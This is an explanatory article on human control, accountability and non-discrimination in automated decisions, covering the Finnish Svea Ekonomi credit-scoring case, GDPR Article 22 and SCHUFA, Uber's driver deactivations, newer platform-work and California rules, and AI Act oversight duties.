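# Human Control, Accountability and Non-Discrimination in AI Decision-Making

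## What it means for a machine to decide about a person

Automated decision-making is the use of software to produce an outcome for a particular person, such as a loan, a place on a shortlist, a welfare payment or a hospital referral. People may or may not take part in the process. European data protection law restricts *solely automated* decisions, in which no person had meaningful involvement. Laws and policy texts on artificial intelligence usually combine three demands: a person should keep control of decisions that affect people, someone should answer for the results, and the software should not discriminate. These demands are distinct, and a single decision to refuse a loan can meet one of them while failing another.

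### One loan, from data to refusal

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties who lived in a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, describes how this happened.

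Svea Ekonomi started with its own records on the man, information from a register of payment defaults, and a score from an outside company. Neither the records nor the register showed any default. The lender did not look into his income or finances, and the application did not require him to state them. That left the scoring system with his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue.

A model then turned those facts into a prediction. A model here is a rule derived from the records of many past borrowers and applied to a new one. The more common a poor credit history was in a group, the fewer points this model gave its members. Men default more often than women, so a man got fewer points than a woman, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Scoring of this kind is based on the assumption that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics did. The same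 assumption appears in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

The points make up a score, which has no effect until a lender sets a threshold. If *s* is the applicant's score and *t* the threshold, the lender grants the loan when *s* ≥ *t* and refuses it otherwise. Setting *t* is a commercial judgement about how many defaults the lender will accept for how much business, and the statistics do not determine it. According to AlgorithmWatch, the man would have met the lender's criteria had he been a woman, or a Swedish speaker. Assuming the points simply add up, being a man and speaking Finnish must therefore each have lost him at least *t* − *s* points, the amount by which he fell short.

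He asked the company for reasons. It first replied that it did not have to justify its decision, and then that it had relied on a statistical scoring service that did not consider individual applicants' creditworthiness. The company conceded that this might seem unfair to an applicant.

### Where a person could stand

A person could have changed the outcome at four points on this path, beginning with the design of the system. Somebody chose to count gender and mother tongue, and that choice affected every later applicant, though the person who made it met none of them. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the *provider* (here the scoring company), and the company that uses it in its own work is the *deployer* (here the lender).

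The deployer sets the threshold. A credit manager who lowers *t* by a few points approves everyone who scored just below the old threshold, perhaps including this applicant, again without reading any files.

Most people picture human control as a person approving individual cases. A lending system works this way, with a *human in the loop*, if no refusal takes effect until a credit officer has signed it. If the system grants and refuses loans by itself while a manager watches the refusal rate and can step in or switch it off, it has a *human on the loop*. The credit officer is a *reviewer*, who checks individual outputs, and the manager is an *overseer*, who supervises the running system without approving each decision. Either may *override* the system, for instance by granting a loan despite a low score. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that legal rules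 regularly affect whether organisations keep people in the loop or take them out.

The last chance for a person to review the decision is the appeal, which comes after the refusal has taken effect. Whoever hears the appeal needs to know what went into the score.

With people involved at so many points, it is fair to ask whether a machine ever decides anything. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, considered this question for the EU's first rule on the subject. Bygrave thought "decision" should be read broadly enough to include those made by software, even though one could argue that a decision is a mental act. One reason was that a program's logical steps resemble a person's closely enough for the purpose, and another was that whoever programmed it is still a human decision-maker. But the programmer cannot also count as the human involvement that takes a decision out of the "solely automated"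 category. People write all software, so no decision would ever be solely automated and the rule would have no effect. Bygrave's test applies to the individual decision, which is solely automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before it becomes final, so a credit refusal that an officer signs without reading is still solely automated.

### From a French statute to the GDPR

Legal limits on automated decisions about people are older than online credit. On 21 December 1977 the French Senate adopted the final text of a data protection bill, which became law on 6 January 1978. Under Article 2 of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court ruling that involves a judgement of someone's conduct may not rest, even in part, on an automated profile of that person. An administrative or private decision may rest on a profile as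 long as it is not the only basis, so a bank could refuse a loan partly because of one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, loses this distinction by attaching the word "solely" to the court rulings. Article 3 of the French bill added a right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result. Forty years later, Forteza (2018), in *Amendement No CL104*, repeated the distinction between court rulings and other decisions in wording that a committee of the National Assembly adopted for a new data protection bill.

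Bygrave counts less than a handful of countries with such a rule before 1995, including Portugal and Spain. The rule spread more widely through EU law. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a directive that repeated the French sentence on administrative and private decisions almost phrase for phrase. Member states must write directives into their national law.

Bygrave quotes two reasons from the Commission that are slightly in tension. The first was that people would have no influence over decisions about themselves if powerful institutions with extensive profiles based those decisions only on a "data shadow". The second, from 1992, was that a human decision-maker, such as an official or a bank clerk, may give too much weight to a machine's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. If this is right, adding a clerk to the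 process may change little. Bygrave also sees in these comments a concern for human dignity. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces that theme through the history of data protection law.

The 1992 draft of the directive covered only decisions that went against a person, and the Commission used a loan application as an example. A lender could grant credit based on an automatic score alone, but if the score was negative, it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The final directive of 1995 dropped the word "adversely" and gave everyone a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness. National parliaments could decide what form this protection took. Norway's law left it to individuals to invoke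 the right, while Belgium's prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. Bygrave thought the principle was important but poorly drafted, and he compared the right to a house of cards because so many conditions had to hold at once for it to apply.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's current data protection law, keeps the rule as Article 22 and has applied since 25 May 2018. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which is close to what happened to the man in Finland. Under the same passage, those who profile people should also prevent discriminatory effects.

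Statements of AI principles then made it central. In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission listed human oversight, non-discrimination and accountability among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles that also covered fairness and accountability. The EU's AI Act later made some of these principles binding, and *Artificial intelligence and financial services* notes that the Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. The older rule is also changing. Rijo reports that the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions since February 2026, subject to safeguards. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White describes the negotiating position on amending the GDPR that member states agreed in October 2026.

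### Who decides, who answers, who is treated unequally

Suppose that Svea Ekonomi had asked a conscientious credit officer to review the man's application, with time to read his file and authority to override the score. The officer sees a score below the threshold, thinks it over and confirms the refusal. A person has now made the decision, but the man has still received fewer points for being a man.

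That is *direct discrimination* (disparate treatment, in American law): treating someone worse because of a *protected characteristic*, a legally protected trait such as sex, race, age or disability. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal reached that conclusion about the real case in March 2018. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes the finding as "direct multiple discrimination" because several grounds worked together. According to a later summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2020), the tribunal found that using gender was prohibited without exception and using native language was particularly reprehensible, but that taking age into account might be acceptable, mainly for young people. The Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who had brought the case, called it the first legal decision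 on discrimination in automated lending and added, in a statement published by Equinet, that other creditors appeared to score people similarly.

Even if the lender had deleted gender and language from the model, a model that kept the postcode would still have separated Finnish and Swedish speakers to some degree, because Finland's Swedish speakers live mostly along the coast. The postcode would then be a *proxy*, a seemingly neutral input that stands in for a protected characteristic. If a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender cannot justify it, the rule is *indirect discrimination* (disparate impact).

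A lender could score applicants only on their own record of paying bills, which the tribunal would have accepted as a basis for lending, and have its website refuse everyone under the threshold within seconds. Perhaps nobody would lose points for belonging to a group, but there would still be no person involved in the decision. A different authority raised this objection against Svea Ekonomi under a different law. The EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish release republished by the board of EU data protection authorities, concerns a different applicant, who had complained about how the company assessed creditworthiness. The data protection ombudsman rejected the company's upper age limit, classed its online credit service as automated decision-making under Article 22, and ordered it to explain the logic to the applicant.

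*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. In this case an identifiable lender, Svea Ekonomi, had to defend its scoring before the tribunal, but only after it had treated the man unequally. *Liability*, one form of accountability, is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm; here the tribunal threatened a fine of €100,000 to enforce its ban. The GDPR uses "accountability" more narrowly, for an organisation's duty to comply with data protection principles and be able to demonstrate it. Svea Ekonomi's country manager argued that a lender must be free to make its own overall assessment and that no outside body should define its credit criteria. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

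In the German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and replied that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that the agency had the explanation but said it had decided nothing, while the lender had made the decision but did not have the explanation. Even a thoughtful loan officer could not have explained the score to her. The CJEU's own summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says that the score itself counts as the automated decision where clients such as banks give it a determining role. Finland's supervisor had focused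 on the lenders in 2020, reminding banks that they are responsible for lawful lending even when an outside agency does the scoring.

An applicant refused credit today has more rights than the man refused in 2015. New EU consumer credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a notice from the Handelsverband, the Austrian retail association. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, consumers can obtain human intervention from the lender whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. Finnish lenders must also, as a rule, give written grounds for a refusal on request. Yet FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that, eight years after the tribunal's ruling, some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful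 under equality legislation.

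## The view that a person must take the final decision

Borrowers in the EU can now ask for a person to step in when software has assessed their credit. Some critics of automated decisions think that is too late, and that no refusal, dismissal or cut in benefits should take effect until a person has considered the case and decided it. They believe an institution should not leave certain decisions about people to a machine, even if the machine is more accurate than a person.

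### Reasons for insisting on a person

Dignity is the reason closest to the law's history. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the European rule with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". The phrase echoes German constitutional law, under which the state violates people's dignity when it treats them as mere objects, an idea that goes back to Kant. The scoring model in the Finnish case illustrates this concern because it scored the man on how often people like him had poor credit histories, not on anything he had done.

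Loan officers generalise about applicants, as scoring formulas do, but an applicant can argue with a loan officer. Waldron (2011), in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, argues that applying a legal norm to a person is unlike deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a derelict house, because the person has a point of view and whoever applies the norm has to consider it. A hearing of this kind needs a listener who might change their mind because of what they hear, and a points formula cannot take account of an objection that its designers did not code for.

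Progress in AI has weakened this part of the argument, since a language model can read a letter of appeal and revise its recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give a reason that does not depend on what software can do. They argue that in a liberal democracy, those who pass judgment should themselves be open to judgment, through the same processes and with the same effects. A machine cannot lose its livelihood or go to prison, so it would fail this condition even if its rulings matched a good judge's word for word.

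A person may also be needed for cases that nobody foresaw. Aristotle observed that a general rule will sometimes give the wrong result because it is general, and that someone must then correct it as the lawmaker would have done. A statistical model has the same weakness, because its makers derive it from past cases. Suppose a driver's customer ratings fall sharply while their child is in hospital. A manager who hears about this can disregard the ratings without changing the rule for anyone else. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, adds that AI systems lack common sense and might make catastrophic mistakes that nobody expects of a human, such as giving away everything a person owns. Shany's other example, operating on the wrong organ, is less persuasive, because human surgeons have made that mistake too.

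Shany also warns that when a system has passed through many companies and behaves unpredictably, it can be hard to find a specific person responsible for what it did, and that this may erode the right to an effective remedy. If a person takes the final decision, there is at least someone who can be asked to explain it.

UNESCO's member states adopted a limited version of this view in the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation provides that "final human determination should apply" where a decision could have an irreversible or barely reversible impact, or may involve life and death. It also allows people to cede control to AI in limited contexts for the sake of efficacy, as long as ultimate responsibility stays with humans. The Recommendation is not binding. Its wording would not obviously cover the Finnish loan, since a refused applicant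 can try another lender, but it is harder to say whether it would cover the loss of a livelihood.

### What Article 22 forbids and permits

Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) is binding and covers decisions that are much more ordinary. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similarly significant degree. Ending someone's contract has a legal effect. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal position, but the regulation's preamble counts an automatic online refusal as similarly significant.

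If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. National laws under the 1995 directive differed on whether people had to invoke the right themselves. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle and that people do not have to invoke it.

The exceptions are broad. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU held that those measures must include the same rights.

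A further paragraph allows solely automated decisions to be based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in either case. Gender and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so this restriction would not have stopped the Finnish model from using them.

Article 22 therefore does not always require a person to take the final decision. Once an exception applies, software may decide, and a person need only review the case afterwards if someone asks, which many people will not know to do. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a trade-press report, mentions a survey by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

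### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this defence gave the EU's highest court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The German court had asked whether producing a score counts as a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

On the first condition, the CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges readily found that the second condition was met, because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third, they relied on the German court's factual finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. A score with that much influence significantly affects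 the applicant even before a bank employee considers the application.

The judges also worried that, if the score counted only as a preparatory step, an agency could evade Article 22's restrictions even though its score largely settled the outcome. After the ruling, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs its own exception to those restrictions. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, since the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

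A bank cannot solve the problem by having an officer sign each refusal if the officers nearly always follow the score. Conversely, if a bank's officers regularly lend to people with poor scores because of something else in the file, the score no longer seems to have a determining role, and producing it may not count as a decision. The legal position of the agency that produces the score thus depends partly on how its clients behave, and the same score could count as a decision when one bank buys it but not when another does. The judges did not set a percentage at which the score's influence becomes decisive.

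Other authorities have been similarly strict. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. It also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes or sites.

### When a reviewer does not count

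A company can also have its own employees review the software's output before acting on it. Uber did this with drivers it suspected of fraud, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the arrangement on 4 April 2023. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the cases of four drivers. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then confirmed it or ruled it out. Internal protocols required these employees to look at facts beyond the software's output first.

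Although a human was nominally in the loop, the court found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which the court accepted made real human intervention plausible.

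According to Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, the judges thought the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and overturned the lower court on this point. Jacob Turner, who wrote the note, had advised the drivers' lawyer on parts of the case, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record of the ruling by the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same account. The judges ruled this way because Uber did not show that the two employees had read the files with care, although they may have done so.

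BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer needs all the relevant data and the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch regulator published similar guidance in July 2025. It requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This is sensible, because a reviewer who sees only those inputs can do little more than repeat the calculation or defer to it. Even the United Kingdom's looser regime, in its section on *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

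### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivations that it found had involved no employee. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

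The authority said that from 2018 to 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. If it flagged suspected fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives two possible triggers: an apparently unnecessary detour that raised the fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation.

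Drivers lost their income from Uber for as long as their accounts stayed closed. The CNIL attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, objected in a statement quoted by PPC Land that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

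Uber disputes the decision. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber's safeguards include human reviews and appeals. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not close those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. The last claim contradicts the authority on the most serious part of the case. In its reported statements, Uber does not deny automating temporary suspensions.

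The company also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers had been affected. According to its figures, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. At ten or eleven accounts a month, a manager could also have read every file and telephoned every driver, which weakens any defence that human review was impractical.

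The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, though PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* recorded that Uber had stopped the violations and appealed, and that there was no final judgment. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis according to which courts have annulled, or companies are still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced. It also notes that the case would have been different under the European Commission's proposal to loosen Article 22.

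### Newer rules on firing and hiring

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". This goes further than the GDPR because it is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it makes no exception for consent or the needs of a contract. Because it explicitly covers suspension, a platform could not defend an automatic shutdown on the grounds that it was brief.

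The directive also protects the people who oversee such systems from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including overriding the software. Without this protection, employees who feared for their positions would have a reason to accept the software's decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) distinguishes between degrees of reliance on automated decision systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog's critical account, an employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on one may do so only after a human reviewer has corroborated the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work samples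 or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds no such support, or thinks the output is wrong, partial or misleading, the employer must disregard it.

Suppose that a warehouse system flags a packer as too slow. The law forbids the manager from dismissing the packer solely because of the flag. If the flag is the main reason, the manager must look for other evidence, and may discover that the packer's scanner was broken. If it is a minor consideration among several, the manager has no duty to corroborate it. A lot will depend on what counts as relying "primarily" on the flag, and the employer will usually be the first to judge.

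The blog's example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore with about 2,500 full-time staff, where the company dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. A lawyer for Amazon had written that its system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. SB 947 now requires more than a power to override, although the blog describes the two as close. A reviewer under SB 947 has to find evidence before the dismissal can go ahead, whereas a supervisor who can override the system may do nothing.

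Enforcement may be the weaker part of the law. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can pursue it, so a dismissed worker cannot sue. Workers learn only afterwards that a system was used. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required advance notice, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements". Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, complained that even the new laws make companies meet too many requirements for each tool.

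From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with the California privacy regulator's rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about employment, lending, housing, education and health care. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the Dutch regulator's, but the Californian rules mostly give people notice, access to information and, in some cases, an opt-out, rather than prohibiting the decision.

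European regulators' joint enforcement action for 2027 will cover automated decision-making in recruitment, a field the GDPR's preamble mentions alongside online credit. The action will include AI tools, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, and the headline of the CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* confirms the topic. The regulators chose it at a meeting in November 2026, as the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy* reports. Privacy Track describes a typical difficulty in which a recruiter can reject an applicant with a single click but seldom has grounds for overruling the software. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that an employer in this position would have to show what its recruiters added to the decision.

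### Does the human step matter in itself?

These rules require a person to take the decision and specify what that person must know, read and be able to change. A human step is not enough in itself, since the signatures of Uber's two risk employees did not satisfy the court. The fourth driver's case was different because of the interview.

Suppose a manager at Uber reads one driver's file, speaks to nobody and confirms the software's recommendation to close the account. Software closes a second driver's account without human involvement, but that driver appeals the same afternoon and talks to someone who has the power to reopen it. A person took the decision only in the first case, yet most people would probably say that Uber treated the second driver better. This suggests that being heard matters more than who takes the final decision.

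The example works only because the appeal is quick. A driver who waits three weeks for a hearing loses three weeks' income, and a later apology does not replace it. The case for requiring a person *before* the decision takes effect is therefore strongest where the harm starts at once and is hard to undo, which are roughly the cases for which UNESCO recommends it. It is weaker for a refused loan that the lender can still grant the next day.

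Holding someone answerable does not require a human decision either. The Dutch authority could fine Uber without finding an employee who had closed the accounts, and the violation was that no employee had. Shany's worry is stronger when several companies have built and used a system and each blames another, but the law could deal with that by making one of them responsible in advance.

Mercy does require someone with discretion, but that person could sit on an appeal panel and see only the unusual cases. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. A manager who forgives the parent of a sick child may be slower to forgive a driver who explains the same situation badly or in a second language.

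Dignity is the one reason that is hard to treat this way, and Article 22 contains some evidence that its drafters cared about more than results. None of its exceptions concerns accuracy, so a lender cannot escape the prohibition by proving that its model makes fewer mistakes than its staff. That omission would be strange if the rule existed only to prevent mistakes. The exception for consent is further evidence, because consent does not make a score more accurate. The exception makes sense if applicants have a claim to be treated in a certain way and can waive it. However, dignity does not fully explain the exception. German constitutional law does not regard dignity as something a person can waive, and an applicant who must tick a box to get a loan has hardly made a free choice.

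Someone who values the human step for its own sake can accept all this and still want a person to decide. But they must want this even when the person hears nothing new and changes nothing, and even when people wrongly refuse more applicants than the software would. Most arguments for a human decision depend on a reviewer who listens, notices unusual cases and is willing to disagree with the software. Whether reviewers do these things is an empirical question.

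## The view that people must supervise the system, not each decision

A bank's fraud filter checks card payments while customers wait at the till. If staff spent one minute on each of a million payments, the bank would need about 2,000 people for a full working day, and most customers would leave before their payment was checked. Supporters of supervision conclude that control over such a system has to mean that someone understands what it does, notices when it goes wrong, and can stop and correct it, rather than that someone reviews each output.

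Checking everything can work poorly at much smaller volumes too. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which left under 15 seconds for each. Participants often went through every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some also liked to pick out tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The researchers set a tight time limit, as employers also do, so the workshops do not show that checking everything fails when people have more time.

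Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person in the loop a gate and a person on the loop a switch. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing. Software that must wait for someone's approval has a gate, while software that gives them ten minutes to object and then goes ahead has a switch, even if the person sits at the same desk and looks at the same screen in both cases. Overseers can watch a live dashboard, go through the logs every week, or set limits in advance and revise them later, but only live supervision can still change the decision at hand.

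### Meaningful human control

The philosophical basis for this view comes from arguments about weapons. In the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats worried about weapons that choose their own targets began to call for "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" matters because a soldier who fires whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, describe how the legal debate on oversight later spread from weapons to civilian AI.

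*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes a definition of meaningful human control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people control what they do if they act through a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

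A system meets the *tracking* condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It meets the *tracing* condition if at least one person involved in its design or use understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A hospital might use software to order its waiting list for hip replacements. The surgeons want patients to come first if they are in severe pain or will soon be unable to walk. One can test tracking by changing a fact that matters to the surgeons and seeing whether the list changes. If a patient's hip gets worse and she moves up, the software is tracking the surgeons' reasons on that point. But if she moves up only when she phones the hospital, because the software learned from old records in which persistent callers got earlier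 dates, it fails the tracking condition. A surgeon who signs the list every morning without noticing this does not correct it.

Tracing can fail in the same hospital. Suppose the engineer knows that the software cannot read scanned letters from family doctors, but does not know that the hospital depends on them. The hospital's manager accepts responsibility for the list, but does not know that the software ignores the letters. Tracing requires at least one person to have both the knowledge and the responsibility. The hospital could meet this condition by teaching a senior surgeon the software's limits and putting that surgeon in charge of it. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each place on the list.

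The definition in this account does not by itself settle whose reasons count as "relevant". The scoring model that refused the Finnish borrower presumably tracked its users' wish to avoid bad debts but not the reasons behind equality law. A lender and a refused applicant will disagree about which of these reasons are relevant.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

The EU wrote this kind of supervision into Article 14 of the AI Act, although the article does not apply yet. It covers high-risk systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues note that earlier EU guidelines also linked oversight to human autonomy, which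 Article 14 does not mention.

The provider must supply the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For a manager in charge of credit scoring, they might look like this:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it. The manager knows that scores are unreliable for people who have just moved to the country, and notices if refusals double overnight.
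- (b) Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 could stand for a probability of default or only for a place in a ranking.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For a lender, a safe state presumably means that applications wait for a member of staff, and not that everyone gets a refusal.

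Awareness of automation bias is an odd thing to require of a product, because a provider can put a warning on the screen, but an inspector can hardly check whether the manager still has it in mind hours later. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard this requirement will be to enforce. They also argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

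Article 14 does require people to check individual results from one kind of system. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

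### What it requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. As a rule, they must keep the system's logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying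 with the governance rules of financial services law.

The provider designs the system, so it is mainly responsible for whether the screen shows why an applicant scored badly. The deployer handles staffing and is responsible for how much time the reviewer has to consider that explanation. The provider may leave some safeguards for the deployer to put in place, but must identify them before selling the system.

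Corrêa and colleagues criticise this division because the provider chooses the safeguards without knowing much about where the system will be used. An alarm threshold that suits a large bank may be useless to a small lender with thirty applications a week. The Act requires providers to collect performance data once a system is on the market, but Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to talk before its first use. They also worry that Article 14 concentrates on technical measures and so leaves too much to individual overseers, whom they call the weakest link in the chain.

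### Who can oversee effectively

The two articles list abilities and resources, but they do not explain when oversight works. Sterz and colleagues, a mostly German group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, proposed an answer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). As Faas and colleagues explain it, an overseer is effective if and only if they have *causal power* (the means to intervene), *epistemic access* (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), *self-control* (being in charge of their own actions and not, for instance, exhausted or drunk) and *fitting intentions* (wanting to do the job properly).

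The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted these conditions in its guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), but changed one of them. It replaced Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control with "agency", which it explains as being able to override the system when appropriate. This nearly repeats the condition of causal power, and the list no longer covers tiredness, although the EDPS discusses workload and working conditions elsewhere. The original version seems more useful, because a person can have full power to intervene and be too tired to use it.

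Much of the guidance, which does not offer a legal interpretation, concerns assumptions that the EDPS considers false. One is that a decision is not automated as long as a person supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to organise oversight as if the system were deciding by itself. The EDPS also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a defective system. A company that expects its staff to catch errors may test the software less thoroughly before using it, and the errors that remain are often subtle ones that even trained people miss.

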